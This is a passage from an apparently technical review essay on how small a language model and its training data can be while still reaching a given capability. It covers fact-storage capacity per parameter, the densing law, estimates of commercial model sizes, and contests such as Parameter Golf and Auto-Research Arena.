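| "It is himself that Tom blamed", not "It is himself that blamed Tom" | 37.2% | 78.9% | 49.6% |
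| Questions about part of a subject that is itself a clause | 40.4% | 52.2% | 49.9% |
| Which quantifiers can follow "there is" | 23.4% | 51.8% | 57.6% |

The small model beat Llama-3 70B on three of the four, but both scored close to chance on one of those three. For the sentences with "himself", replacing only 0.01% of the text, which supplied about 30 examples, was enough to reach 72.3%. Accuracy for "ever" changed less regularly with the amount of text replaced. It was 41.9% with 0.01%, 31.0% with 0.1% and 69.4% with 1%. Differences between training runs may explain some of this, so the exact amounts needed are uncertain.

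The result shows that 124 million parameters are enough to learn most of these constructions to some extent, and that the original failures came mainly from a shortage of examples. Someone who had tested only models trained on ordinary web text might have blamed the model's size instead. But this was a favourable case, because the added sentences followed the same templates as the test. The result does not show that the small model has a better command of English than Llama-3 70B, which scored well above the original small model on BLiMP as a whole.

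### Earlier training

Earlier training can further reduce the need for text on a particular subject, as the experiments with astronomy, Rust and Chinese showed in small models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* also reports a test of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from which researchers had removed about 97% of the Rust code. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the text.

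When the researchers restored the missing code, the model closed half of that gap after 9.4 million tokens of mixed text. A model trained from scratch on everything needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy. About 0.2% of the text was Rust, so the paper's figures imply that the models needed the following amounts of Rust to reach about 64% accuracy.

| What is counted | Rust tokens |
|---|---|
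| Everything needed when training from scratch | about 1 million |
| The addition needed after general training | about 21,000 |
| That addition plus the Rust left in the filtered text | about 280,000 |

The largest of these amounts is nearly 50 times the smallest. The 21,000 tokens were enough for a model that had already trained on almost 4 billion tokens, mostly from other text.

To test whether the saving arose only because a more advanced model learns anything faster, the researchers used the capitals of countries. They left the capitals in the training text but didn't train the model to predict them until a chosen stage, which they varied. Starting from the latest stage, one model needed 1.8% of the tokens it would have needed from scratch. When the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn them from that stage as it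 needed for the true ones, but only 1.3 times as many from scratch. Most of the saving was therefore specific to the true capitals, which earlier training had apparently prepared the model to learn.

Any minimum for the data needed to learn a capability therefore has to specify what the model learned beforehand, as well as the target, the text and the number of passes. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, is an extreme case. It has 300 million parameters and was trained on no human language, only 150 billion bytes of artificial sequences, each produced by a different randomly generated program. With its parameters then fixed, its predictions improve as it processes Wikipedia text in one of six languages. The loss falls from 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes.

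Some of the variation between languages comes from their scripts, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Predicting text at this level also falls far short of writing a story or answering a question. Still, the model reached this target with no English in training and about a megabyte of English in use.

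## Stored facts, reasoning and the size of a model

Experiments can't show that every possible training method would fail on a smaller model, but for stored facts a counting argument can. A model with 8-bit parameters has a limited number of possible states. If there are more possible sets of facts than states, the model can't store some of those sets, however it is trained. This argument gives the firmest known lower bound on model size. The bound covers only facts stored in the parameters, and some researchers think a model that looked facts up instead could reason well at a much smaller size.

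### Counting facts in bits

A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely values. Choosing among 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A model with P parameters of 8 bits each can store at most 8P bits of facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close real models come to that limit. They invented people with random attributes, because the counting argument works only for random facts. A designer who knew the facts in advance could write them into the architecture, and the network would need no trainable parameters to store them. AdderBoard's contestants similarly built knowledge of addition into their designs.

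| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no bits. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote each biography from sentence templates, 50 for each attribute, and shuffled the sentences, so a model was almost never trained on the same text twice. They used the probabilities a model gave to the correct values to calculate how much it had learned. For a person's university, a probability of 1/300 is no better than chance, and a probability of 1/2 means the model has learned 7.2 of the 8.2 bits.

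Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Every model learned almost all the facts if doing so required at most 1.8 bits per parameter.

In these experiments, models with B/1.8 parameters can store B bits of facts and models with fewer than B/2.3 cannot, so the smallest sufficient size lies within a range of about 28%. No estimate of the smallest model that can reach a given loss is nearly as precise. The range also held for several other architectures, including one without the layers that researchers usually credit with storing facts.

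Models store less information per parameter when the training data repeats each fact fewer times. When the data stated each fact 100 times, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A developer can therefore halve the size of the model by repeating the facts ten times as often, but this takes about five times the training compute.

Irrelevant text can do more damage. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half, apparently because the models learned which text to store.

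### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that the models they trained could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with and without the model's help, and counted the difference as memorized. As they added strings to the training data, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

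The two figures probably differ because the tasks differ. To recall a random string, a model only has to continue it from its beginning. In the biographies, the wording and order of the sentences change, so the model has to link each value to a person's name, and it also uses some capacity on the English around the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly less when each person had a single fixed biography, and concluded that these models wasted capacity on memorizing sentence structures.

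Training time may also contribute, since Morris and colleagues trained until memorization stopped increasing, while Allen-Zhu and Li stopped after a fixed number of repetitions. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have raised their figure much.

The 2-bit figure is more useful for someone who wants a model to answer questions, because models can memorize text without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li report from their earlier work that when biographies varied too little, models could repeat them word for word but could use almost none of the facts to answer questions.

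### From facts to a minimum size

Suppose a model has to know the attributes of 10 million invented people. Learning which of 160 million possible names are in use takes about 4 bits per person. With the attributes included, each person takes about 51.6 bits, so the whole set takes about 516 million. Dividing that total by the number of bits the model can store per parameter gives the number of parameters it needs.

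| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of an 8-bit parameter holds facts | 8 | 65 million |
| Capacity for random strings | 3.6 | 143 million |
| Highest capacity found for biographies | 2.3 | 224 million |
| Capacity at which all tested models succeeded | 1.8 | 287 million |
| Each fact appears only 100 times | 1 | 516 million |
| Parameters compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 737 million |

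Only the first row is a proven lower bound, and it applies to 8-bit parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, the bound would fall to 32 million parameters. The other rows depend on how current models learn. If the factor of twenty for junk text applied here too, the 516 million in the fifth row would become about 10 billion, so cleaning or labelling the training text could matter more than any choice of architecture.

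The last row shows why the number of parameters can be a poor guide to the memory a model takes up. Compressing trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to about a third. An 8-bit model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would need about 258 megabytes for these facts, while a 4-bit model would need more parameters and about 369 megabytes.

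If the model can look people up in a file, none of these rows applies. The 516 million bits take up about 65 megabytes, and the model only has to find the right entry and read it. Doubling the number of people doubles the size of the file but not of the model. The model still needs enough parameters to understand the question and use the answer, but the counting argument doesn't show how many.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they store few facts. Without any supporting passage, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 3.9% of the questions in one factual test, compared with 34.7% for the same design trained on ordinary text. When the test supplied a passage, the models trained on anonymized text were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. The results suggest that training can suppress stored facts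 without destroying the ability to use supplied ones, but they don't show that a smaller model could then do the work of a larger one.

### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

If facts take up parameters, the facts a model knows should indicate its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of leading commercial models this way. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. He then fitted a line relating score to size for models with published sizes, and used it to estimate the commercial models' sizes from their scores.

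The counting argument supports the idea but not the numbers. At roughly 10 bits each, 1,400 answers contain about 14,000 bits, which would fit into 7,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The rest of the estimate depends on the assumption that a model storing these facts also stores roughly as many other facts as an open model with the same score.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers who give their names as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the code didn't match the paper. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero at a difficult level. Li wrote that he left such scores negative, but the code raised them to zero.

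This greatly affected the estimates, because small models guess more. When negative scores were allowed, the average for models under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line through the scores became steeper, so the same difference in score implied a smaller difference in size. A model that scored 0.1 higher than another would be about 4.8 times as large according to Li's original line, but only 2.3 times as large without the adjustment.

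Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. One question is which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer is "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
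| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Benjamin and Lawrence present their own figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li largely agreed. He replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper in about four days without review. He also showed that reasonable changes to the scoring gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open models, but Benjamin and Lawrence found another that fitted them slightly better and gave much lower sizes for the commercial models, so a good fit isn't enough to decide which rule to use.

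Li's revised version drops the deduction for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions, but it still gives unreliable estimates for models that decline to answer. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. Even among models of known size, it estimates about 490 billion parameters for one that has 70 billion. Above a trillion parameters, the fitted line is based on only two open models.

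A model's answers can also understate how many facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. When the models reasoned first, they failed to recall only 11% or 12%.

The trend of factual recall rising with model size is better supported than the individual estimates. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, although Meta's Llama models did better than others of their size and Google's Gemma models did worse. Li also found that recall at a given size hardly changed across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After he accounted for size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable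 from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence tried several ways to overturn an earlier version of this result and failed.

### The case for a small reasoning model

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that today's models are large partly because they memorize so much of the internet, much of it worthless. He imagined a "cognitive core" that keeps the ability to think but looks up most facts, and suggested it might eventually need only about a billion parameters.

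A small model that looks facts up can replace a large one only if stored facts take up much of the large model and reasoning works without them. A small network must also be able to do that reasoning, and looking facts up must be a good substitute for remembering them.

It isn't clear how much of a large model's capacity is used to store facts. No model can hold more than a small fraction of the internet. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at around 7 terabytes. The useful facts might take up little space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store. But Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing every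 fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right about Wikipedia, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters either stores many obscure facts, stores facts inefficiently, or uses most of its parameters for something else. The last possibility would weaken Karpathy's case.

There is better evidence that reasoning and factual recall can improve separately. While recall at a given size stayed flat, Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, and scores on MMLU by about 0.6. If the two abilities depended on size in the same way, recall should have risen too. The comparison is rough because the GPQA and MMLU results each cover only 30 models, and the developers reported the scores themselves and may have trained with these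 well-known tests in mind. GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so the gains don't show that a model can reason about science without knowing any.

Looking facts up is most promising for obscure ones. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieval worked for unpopular facts that models failed to remember. The background knowledge a model needs to know what to look for may be harder to replace. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think to search for it, and a small model could fail in the same way even with a perfect library. Karpathy's proposal therefore depends on how much background knowledge the core has to keep, which nobody seems to have measured.

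### Do knowledge and code need different sizes?

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared the best model size for factual questions with the best size for code. They used nine compute budgets and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and programming tasks. For a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code.

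The training text might have caused this, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models with different proportions of each. More code in the training text raised the best size for code, and more factual text raised the best size for factual questions, though less clearly. But when the share of relevant text was the same, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. The best size also seemed larger for code in less common programming languages, which they suspect small models can't compress as well.

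This supports Karpathy's distinction, but it gives no minimum size for reasoning. Roberts and colleagues found compute-optimal sizes, not the smallest sufficient ones, and the ratio of one to the other may differ for facts and code. They also found that the standard formula for loss fitted their results poorly, which makes it hard to derive minimum sizes from them.

The experiments with different training text used only the smallest budget, because repeating them at larger budgets would have required training well over a thousand more models. The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Writing a program takes planning, but it also requires remembering function names and the conventions of a language, so code may understate the difference between pure reasoning and recall.

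### Seven million parameters

The smallest networks that do well on reasoning tests store almost no facts. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It applies the same two layers many times to improve a draft answer and a set of working numbers. The repetition adds computation without adding parameters.

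The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in these tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The model outscored several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have far more parameters. Large general-purpose systems have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

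The comparison is between a specialized network and general-purpose language models. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on grid puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, and made many altered copies of each by changing colours and rotating grids. She trained separate networks for Sudoku and mazes. None of these networks can read a question in English, and one trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze. A language model that attempts the same puzzles can also write a program or summarize a report.

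The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore good evidence that some kinds of reasoning need very few parameters when the puzzle supplies all the necessary information. It doesn't help much in estimating the size of Karpathy's core, which would have to understand any question a user asks and any document it finds. The Chinese grammar experiments suggest that language alone may take far more than 7 million parameters. A billion parameters would be plenty for grammar, but no one has tested whether the rest would be enough for general reasoning.

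## How far sufficient models have shrunk

Nobody has tested whether a billion parameters are enough for general reasoning, but developers keep releasing smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones. Each of these models lowers the smallest size known to be enough for a given score. That size is an upper bound on the true minimum, which is the size needed under the best possible recipe and doesn't change from year to year. How fast the upper bound falls depends partly on how hard people search, and the trend doesn't show where it will stop.

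### The densing law

Following this trend requires a way to compare models that differ in both size and score. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) do this by estimating how many parameters a *reference model*, trained with one fixed recipe, would need to match the score of the model being evaluated. This estimate is the evaluated model's *effective parameter size*, and dividing it by the model's actual size gives its *capability density*. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

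To convert a model's score to an effective size, Xiao and colleagues first trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They used the results to fit a formula for the loss on correct answers to test questions, with one term for size and one for data. Most of these models were too small to score above chance, so the researchers used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss to score. They use the curve to convert a model's score to a loss, then solve the formula for size, assuming that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

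They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks: MMLU, a set of hard logic tasks, competition mathematics and two sets of short programming problems. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Two more recent models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B, had densities of about 3. The highest density had doubled roughly every three months. The final version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covers 51 models and finds a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

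At that rate, density would have grown about 170-fold in those 26 months, and a model with about 400 million parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from the start of the period. Nobody has shown this for any particular pair of models. The trend line follows the densest model at each date, whatever its size. The underlying hypothesis, as described by Tsinghua University, is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if their developers use the same methods. The paper's best direct comparison covers a much shorter period. In February 2024, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters, about 35% as many as Mistral-7B, matched or beat that model, which had been released four months earlier.

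### What counts as density

Density can rise without any improvement in the recipe. The corrected formula from the section on loss shows this for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its constants differ from those of Xiao and colleagues, so the numbers only illustrate the effect.

| Training tokens | Loss | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.076 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 15 trillion | 2.022 | 23 billion | 2.9 |
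| unlimited | 1.990 | 56 billion | 7.0 |

Training the same model on 15 times as much text almost triples its density, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the trend to larger and better training sets, and note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama-1 and 15 trillion for Llama-3. Part of the rise in density therefore comes from overtraining, which has a limit. In this example, more text can't raise the density above 7, so any further doubling has to come from a better recipe.

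The table also shows that the same drop in loss increases effective size more when the loss is already low. The first drop, of 0.053, multiplies effective size by 2.9, and the second, of only 0.032, multiplies it by another 2.4. With 1 trillion tokens, the loss of even an enormous reference model stays above about 1.902. As a model's loss approaches that value, its effective size grows without limit, so small improvements in loss look like large increases in density.

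### Testing the trend

If a model's training text includes test questions, its score overstates its ability, and the parameter count calculated from that score is too high. Xiao and colleagues excluded models with later instruction tuning because the tuning data may resemble the tests, but they acknowledge that many developers mix such data into pretraining. They also used developers' own reported scores where possible.

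On Li's factual test, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 points, so a doubling adds only about 4.5. If the five benchmarks respond to size in the same way, contamination that raised a model's score by 4.5 points would look like a doubling of density. Contamination that affected all models equally would leave the doubling time roughly unchanged, so contamination exaggerates the trend only if newer models are more contaminated. They plausibly are, because developers now use more synthetic training data, and Xiao and colleagues warn that some models are overoptimized for benchmarks.

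One remedy is to test models on text written after their training. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares pretrained models by how well they compress newly published text, which is a measure of loss. New text can still overlap with old text in meaning, so a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the test is uncontaminated. But a density trend based on such scores would be harder to inflate.

Distillation seems to explain less of the trend than one might expect. When Xiao and colleagues compared models made by distillation or pruning (removing parts of a trained network) with the larger models they came from, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect developers had not trained the others for long enough. But Gemma-2-9B is one of the densest models in the study, so at least one point at the top of the trend depended on a model three times its size.

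The choice of benchmarks matters most, because scores on factual questions don't follow the trend. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's factual questions, ten times the negligible rise he measured. Li accepts that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks and suggests that models now use the parameters devoted to language and procedures more efficiently, though he didn't measure those parameters separately.

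The densing law therefore describes a particular mix of tests, four of which mostly measure reasoning or programming. It can't be used to calculate how small a model with the same knowledge could be. At 2 bits per parameter, a model shrunk along the trend from 70 billion to 400 million parameters could store only about 800 million bits of facts.

Xiao and colleagues also present falling prices as a consequence of their densing law. In December 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. By August 2024, a better model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $0.075, about 267 times less. If cost were proportional to size, the law would account for a factor of about 67 over those 20 months. The remaining factor of four would have to come from other sources, such as more efficient software for running models, so prices don't reliably indicate model size.

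### The fall in the size of leading models

The prices and speeds of many commercial models are the main public evidence of their size. In December 2024, Epoch AI used them to estimate that leading models had become about ten times smaller than GPT-4. Up to GPT-4, the largest models had grown quickly, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, by Epoch's figure, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that growth had continued, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

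| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Epoch AI combined these figures with a model of what it costs to run networks of different sizes and estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, though this could be off by a factor of two. It guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 400 billion.

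The open models of the time are better evidence because their sizes are public. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 across a combined set of benchmarks. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 4% as many were enough to match it on those tests. Contamination can affect this comparison in the same way as the densing law, and the comparison doesn't show how much smaller the model could have been.

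Epoch AI gave four reasons for the fall:

- Demand for AI products grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT, so the cost of running models became more important. Developers responded by overtraining smaller models and, probably, by distilling larger ones.
- Developers switched from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which favour smaller models.
- Models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which made fast, cheap generation more valuable.
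- Developers began generating some of their training text. Generating good text takes a lot of compute, so they could spend more on training without enlarging the model.

The second reason could apply only once, and Epoch AI expected the surge in demand to slow. It also argued that larger models would do better given a large enough budget for running them, because small models may lose track of long texts or miss complex patterns. It therefore forecast that sizes would grow again. It gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60% chance that leading models would grow less than tenfold in the following three years.

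The first forecast is hard to check because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of their recent models. The GPT-5.5 estimates described earlier are consistent with a return to GPT-4's size or beyond, but their error ranges are too wide to confirm it. Open models have clearly grown. The data Li used include two open models with more than a trillion parameters, while the largest one Epoch AI mentioned in 2024 had 405 billion. The second forecast's three-year period ends around 2028.

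Even if leading models have grown again, the earlier small models still suffice for the tasks they could do. Developers enlarge models to reach new levels of performance, and the size needed for a level already reached can keep falling.

### Parameter Golf

Released models differ in size, data, training recipe and target all at once, but contests can hold some of these fixed. In Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran in March and April 2026, entrants competed to train a size-limited model with the lowest loss on unseen pages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The trained parameters and training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom used AI coding agents.

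OpenAI's nine-layer baseline network scored 1.2244 bits per byte. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives 1.058 as the best verified score before the deadline, 13.6% lower than the baseline. OpenAI later accepted an entry with 1.057. Most of the progress came in the first five days, when the best score fell to about 1.12. It fell to 1.064 over the next 30 days and to 1.058 in the last eight.

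The limit was in bytes, so entrants could fit more parameters by storing each one less precisely. Reducing parameters from 8 bits to 6 freed about 4 megabytes, enough for two more layers and wider layers. Entrants simulated the rounding during training to limit the loss of accuracy. Going down to 1 bit seems to have lowered accuracy by more than the extra parameters could recover. Entrants also increased the vocabulary from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and applied some layers more than once, as in the smallest networks in Auto-Research Arena.

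One of the largest early gains came from scoring the same model differently. The baseline test split the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had little context for the first words of each one. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context and lowered the loss by 0.032, almost a fifth of the total improvement, but took 16 times as much computation during the test. Other entrants kept adjusting the model's parameters during the test. In one approach that OpenAI highlights, the model predicted a passage, was scored, and only then trained on that passage. The results therefore show what 16 megabytes can do with extra computation at the time of use, and a single pass through the text would give a higher loss.

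Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared submissions with and without each technique to see which techniques mattered. Most of the apparent benefits nearly vanished among the 429 submissions below 1.10 bits per byte, which suggests that many techniques had looked good because late, strong entries used them. The main exception was combining the network's predictions with a table of how often short sequences of text occur. Among the strong submissions, those that used one version of this method scored 0.080 bits per byte lower on average than those that didn't.

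This last result is doubtful. If submissions without the method average less than 1.10, those with it must average less than 1.02, far below the best score that OpenAI verified. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on entrants' self-reported scores. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions below 0.9 because they suspected that test text had leaked into the models, but less extreme cases of leakage may remain. The verified scores are much more reliable because OpenAI reproduced each record.

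Parameter Golf shows that 16 megabytes are enough to reach a loss of 1.057 under the contest's rules. To find the smallest sufficient model, the organisers would have needed to set a target loss, such as the baseline's 1.2244, and rank entries by file size.

### Auto-Research Arena

Auto-Research Arena, from October 2026, reverses the contest in this way. Chen and colleagues fix the loss at 1.05 bits per byte and reward AI agents for reducing parameters or training tokens. Each search method gets 100 training runs of at most ten minutes each. The text differs from that in Parameter Golf, so the 1.05 bits per byte here can't be compared directly with the 1.058 there.

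This is close to a titration, because the target is fixed in advance, the agents can change almost the whole recipe, and the organisers keep records of candidates that miss the target. The best programs came from agents running on Claude Opus 5 and used 13.20 million parameters (26% of the original) or 152 million tokens (38%). The best agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 15.28 million parameters and 160 million tokens. Both may have been approaching a limit set by the ten minutes of training, but starting from the same program could also explain the similarity. The other five methods using GPT-6 Astra stopped between 18.61 and 33.03 million parameters, so a single search could have given a bound more than twice as high as the best one.

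The two contests don't show the minimum amount of data for each model size. In the token contest, models could have up to 50.3 million parameters, and in the parameter contest, they could use as many tokens as they could process in ten minutes. There is therefore no reason to expect a model with 13.20 million parameters to reach the target on 152 million tokens. Token counts also include repeated text, so the token contest doesn't show how much distinct text is necessary.

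Another search gives one example of the trade-off between model size and training time. Chen and colleagues took a program with 14.09 million parameters that needed 570 seconds to reach the target, and asked the agents to make it faster. The agents cut the time to 450 seconds, but the model grew to 17.56 million parameters.

Every candidate ran with the same random seed, which is a weakness when the smallest passing model only just passes. In one search, that model had a loss of 1.0497, and a different seed might have pushed it over the 1.05 limit.

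The number of attempts can affect the result more than the search method. In a separate experiment with a much easier limit of 2.0 bits per byte, Chen and colleagues gave four searches the same 20 hours of processor time but divided it differently.

| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Smallest passing model | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 0.12 million parameters | 1.99 |
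| 40 minutes | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.06 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.15 |

The smallest sizes differ by a factor of more than 90. The searches with longer training found larger models, even though longer training should make it easier for a small model to pass. Only the first search ended with a loss near the limit of 2.0. The others ended with losses far below it, probably because they ran out of attempts before they had finished shrinking their models. A developer who can afford only a dozen long training runs faces the same problem.

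A recipe that saves data in short runs may not do so in longer ones. When Chen and colleagues reran one of the token-saving programs for an hour, it reached a loss of 0.9593 with 43% fewer tokens than the original program. But its learning rate was set to fall quickly, and by the end of the hour the original had the lower loss, 0.9295 against 0.9478. They didn't run this test on the smallest models.

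### A search that fell short

Ganesan gave his AI agents a harder task than the addition contest. They had to find a model with at most 20 million parameters that predicts FineWeb text as well as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million and scores 1.0658 bits per byte. The system trained each candidate from scratch on a billion tokens of FineWeb.

The starting model scored 1.3376. Changes to the training settings and to the connections between layers lowered the score to 1.2868. A second session reached 1.2716 with four blocks of layers, each applied twice. This closed 24% of the gap to GPT-2 before the search stopped at a spending limit.

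The failure doesn't show that 20 million parameters are too few. The agents were still making progress when the money ran out, and they tried no new architectures in the first session because the system kept assigning them strategies meant for other kinds of problem. The search also kept the training text fixed at a billion tokens, which is only 50 per parameter, while models in other experiments were still improving at 10,000 per parameter.

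There may still be a minimum model size for a fixed training recipe. According to the corrected loss formula, no amount of text would let a model with 20 million parameters match one with 124 million trained on more than about 4 billion tokens. But this extrapolates below the model sizes used to fit the formula, and it assumes that both models use the same recipe, whereas Ganesan was free to use better methods than GPT-2's developers did.

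Parameter Golf suggests that better methods can make up much of the difference. Its baseline scored 1.2244, better than Ganesan's final model, although a 16-megabyte file holds only about 16 million parameters at 8 bits each, or somewhat more with compression. The best verified entries scored slightly better than GPT-2, whose parameters would take up about 248 megabytes at 16 bits each. The comparison is loose, because the two projects may have used different samples of FineWeb and the contest entries used extra computation during the test. With 6-bit parameters and compression, the best entries may also have had more than 20 million parameters. Even so, a researcher who had only Ganesan's result would probably have overestimated how large a model must be to match GPT-2.

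## Why laboratories rarely publish such sweeps

Cost is the obvious explanation for the shortage of titrations; Ganesan's search, for example, ended when it reached its spending limit. Other explanations are that developers gain little from finding a minimum, that the answer soon goes out of date, and that many companies keep the sizes of their models secret. Developers have documented some of these pressures, but no laboratory appears to have said publicly why it hasn't published a titration, so it is an inference that they explain the shortage.

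### What a grid costs

Suppose a laboratory has a model that comfortably reaches the target. Starting from that model, it tries five sizes and five amounts of text, halving each in turn. Compute is proportional to size times tokens, so the whole grid costs

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16)² ≈ 3.75

times as much as its largest run. Tuning multiplies this. The settings that researchers most often tune are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates. For agents that learn to play video games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a search over seven values of each, or 49 combinations, with four model sizes at every compute budget. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 120 language models for a single combination of size and data, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

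| What the laboratory trains | Compute, as a multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|
| Each of the 25 combinations once | 3.75 |
| Each with three random seeds | 11 |
| Each with 49 settings, one seed | 184 |
| Each with 120 settings, one seed | 450 |

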